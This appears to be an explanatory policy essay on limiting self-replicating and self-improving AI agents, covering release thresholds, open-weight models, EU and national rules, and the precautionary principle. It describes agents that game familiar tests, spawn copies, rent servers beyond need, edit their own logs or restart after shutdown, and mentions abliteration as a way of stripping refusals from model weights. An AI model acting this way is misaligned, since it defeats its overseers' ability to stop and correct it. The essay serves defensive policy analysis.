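| Limits on recursive self-improvement | Inspectors inside AI companies | A company counts AI research as ordinary programming | New models arrive faster, but reported use of AI in research stays flat |
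| Safety research and deception tests | Independent researchers | Agents learn to pass familiar tests | Agents do much worse on new tests |
| Delay in granting AI rights | Legislatures and courts | Attached users protect a system anyway | A company keeps a model it wanted to withdraw |
| Cooperation between rivals | Inspectors, helped by verification hardware | One member secretly continues | A member uses far more chips or electricity than it declared |

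### Applying the release thresholds to one agent

Suppose an online shop has an agent that deals with suppliers. The agent saves notes after each job and can spend $5,000 a month on rented servers. When orders pile up, it starts copies of itself that load those notes. This agent has all five properties on Rana and Singh's checklist, so the shop applies their six release thresholds.

| Threshold | The agent now | What the shop should change |
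|---|---|---|
| It can't acquire cloud computers on its own | It rents servers whenever it is busy | Staff rent a fixed set of servers, and only they can add more |
| It can't deploy itself without supervision | It starts copies with its latest notes | New copies start from a version that staff have approved |
| Variants are signed and revocable | Its notes change without a new signature | The shop signs the model, prompt, tools and notes together |
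| It runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment | It can use any website or payment service | It can reach only a short list of services |
| An independent log records its riskiest actions | It can edit its own log | A separate company keeps a log the agent can't change |
| It passes shutdown tests set in advance | Staff stopped it once, on a quiet day | Staff stop it during unfamiliar jobs, with many copies running |

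The first change matters because a fixed set of servers limits how many copies can exist at once, which the agent's existing monthly budget does little to do. At $2 an hour per server, $5,000 pays for about three servers running all month or 2,500 servers running for one hour.

The shutdown tests must show that the agent lets people stop or correct it even in situations unlike its training. Staff should also check that no copy restarts another after it has been shut down.

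Reviewing the notes takes the most work. If 20 copies each save ten notes a day and a reviewer spends two minutes on each note, the review takes almost seven hours a day. The shop will be tempted to check only a sample or to approve notes without reading them properly. It can test how well the review works by adding some harmful notes and counting how many the reviewers catch.

If the review works, the notes still vary, but people choose which ones reach later copies. The thresholds would therefore keep people in control of selection, but they wouldn't ensure that people select well. For example, if the shop's staff approve every note that raises profits, they may breed an agent that misleads suppliers.

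### Models that nobody can recall

Most of these measures are much weaker for open-weight models. If 100,000 people have downloaded a model and 99.9 per cent of them delete it when asked, 100 copies remain, and their owners can share them again. Owners can also run the model on machines that don't check signatures, and they can remove its safeguards. One technique for this, abliteration, edits the weights so that the model stops refusing dangerous requests.

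Complete central control would require every capable developer in every country to stop publishing weights. This would not affect models already published, and outside researchers would lose their best way of studying how advanced models work. Companies that keep their weights private would also have fewer competitors.

The most useful checks come before a model's weights are published. Developers could remove the model's safeguards themselves and then test it with the tools and memory that an agent would have, because someone is likely to do the same after release. They could also offer the model only through their own servers for several months, then publish the weights if nothing went seriously wrong. Müller and his co-authors propose staged releases of this kind. A delay would give defenders time to prepare, but it would not reveal every danger, since some may appear only when thousands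 of people adapt the model.

After developers publish a model, a site such as Hugging Face could require anyone who uploads an altered version to name its parent model. It could also remove dangerous variants, which would slow their spread. A growing number of popular models with no declared parent would show that people were ignoring the naming rule.

### What binds companies today

The European Union's AI Act regulates general-purpose models, and its explanatory text mentions models that copy themselves or train other models as a possible source of serious risk. The rules have applied to new models since August 2025. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission's enforcement powers, which include recalling a model, were due to start on 2 August 2026.

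Companies can comply with the EU's AI Act by following a Code of Practice, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes as voluntary. Those that follow it must assess the risk of losing control of a model, considering both its capabilities and the tools it can use. When the Code appeared, no company's own safety framework fully covered all four risks it specifies, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*. Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports that publishing a model's weights doesn't exempt its developer from the safety section if the model poses systemic risk.

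Companies also set limits for themselves. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said that if a model could fully automate AI research, the company would halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. That version listed autonomous replication only as a subject for further study. Anthropic also voluntarily waits 14 days before it uses a new model for capability research. A company can rewrite such rules when they become inconvenient. Türk calls voluntary self-regulation "nowhere near sufficient", according to Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026).

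A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires the largest AI developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model evades their control. It doesn't limit self-replication or self-improvement.

International statements have gone little further. In September 2026, a group of national leaders called for mandatory testing before deployment. They also asked UN members to explore an institution that could verify compliance and bring states together when AI crosses capability thresholds. Their statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), doesn't specify the thresholds.

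Nine governments and nine companies signed the Paris Call on 9 November, including Britain, France, Anthropic and OpenAI, but not the United States or China. Developers promised mechanisms for shutting down "model operations within their control", including during training and internal use. This doesn't cover downloaded copies or an agent that has already escaped. Developers also acknowledged the risk of people removing safeguards from open models. The full text, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), mentions loss of control but not self-replication or self-improvement. The French safety group CeSIA says the agreement lacks enforcement power (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026).

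### Whether to act before the danger is clear

Müller and colleagues defend early action with the precautionary principle. They quote the Rio Declaration, a 1992 UN statement on the environment, which holds that scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against serious or irreversible damage. They argue that people should prepare for the worst outcomes "within the range of expert opinion", because some experts think AI could cause human society to collapse. They add that nobody can be confident about how much time is left, because companies are secretive and AI progress may speed itself up.

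Boudry replies that restrictions can also do great harm. He blames excessive caution about nuclear power for tens of thousands of early deaths from air pollution, because countries burned fossil fuels instead. During the COVID-19 pandemic, several countries suspended AstraZeneca's vaccine for fear of blood clots, although he says the disease itself caused far more of them. Restricting AI could likewise delay useful medicines. Yet the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, a critic of the precautionary principle, makes an exception for dangers that are both catastrophic and irreversible, and Boudry takes that exception seriously.

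Müller and colleagues go further than the declaration they quote. Cost-effectiveness depends partly on how likely the harm is, but a rule based only on the worst outcome treats a one-in-ten chance the same as one in a billion. Nothing in such a rule would stop governments from banning self-replicating agents, then open models, then all agents, then AI research. Limiting the rule to expert opinion helps only a little, because a single more pessimistic expert widens the range of outcomes to consider, and people disagree about who counts as an expert.

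Worst-case reasoning gives grounds both for and against central control. Hendrycks warns that a repressive government with an advanced AI could build its own values into the system and use it to watch the public, which would make the government almost impossible to remove. Most people would then permanently lose control of their future, even though a few people still controlled the AI. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, Türk thinks a handful of men already have almost unlimited power over AI. An authority that approved every copy of every model would have even more power, unless courts, legislatures and several countries shared control.

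It helps to compare how much each measure would reduce the danger, how much of a burden it would impose, and whether people could reverse it. Having a person approve an agent's servers takes a few minutes each time, and a government could drop the rule if it proved unnecessary, so the rule is worth adopting even if Boudry is right that the danger is remote. A permanent ban on capable open models would be a much greater burden and would concentrate control in fewer hands, so it needs stronger evidence. Delaying the publication of a model's weights is easier to justify, because a company can end the delay whenever it likes but can't take back published weights.
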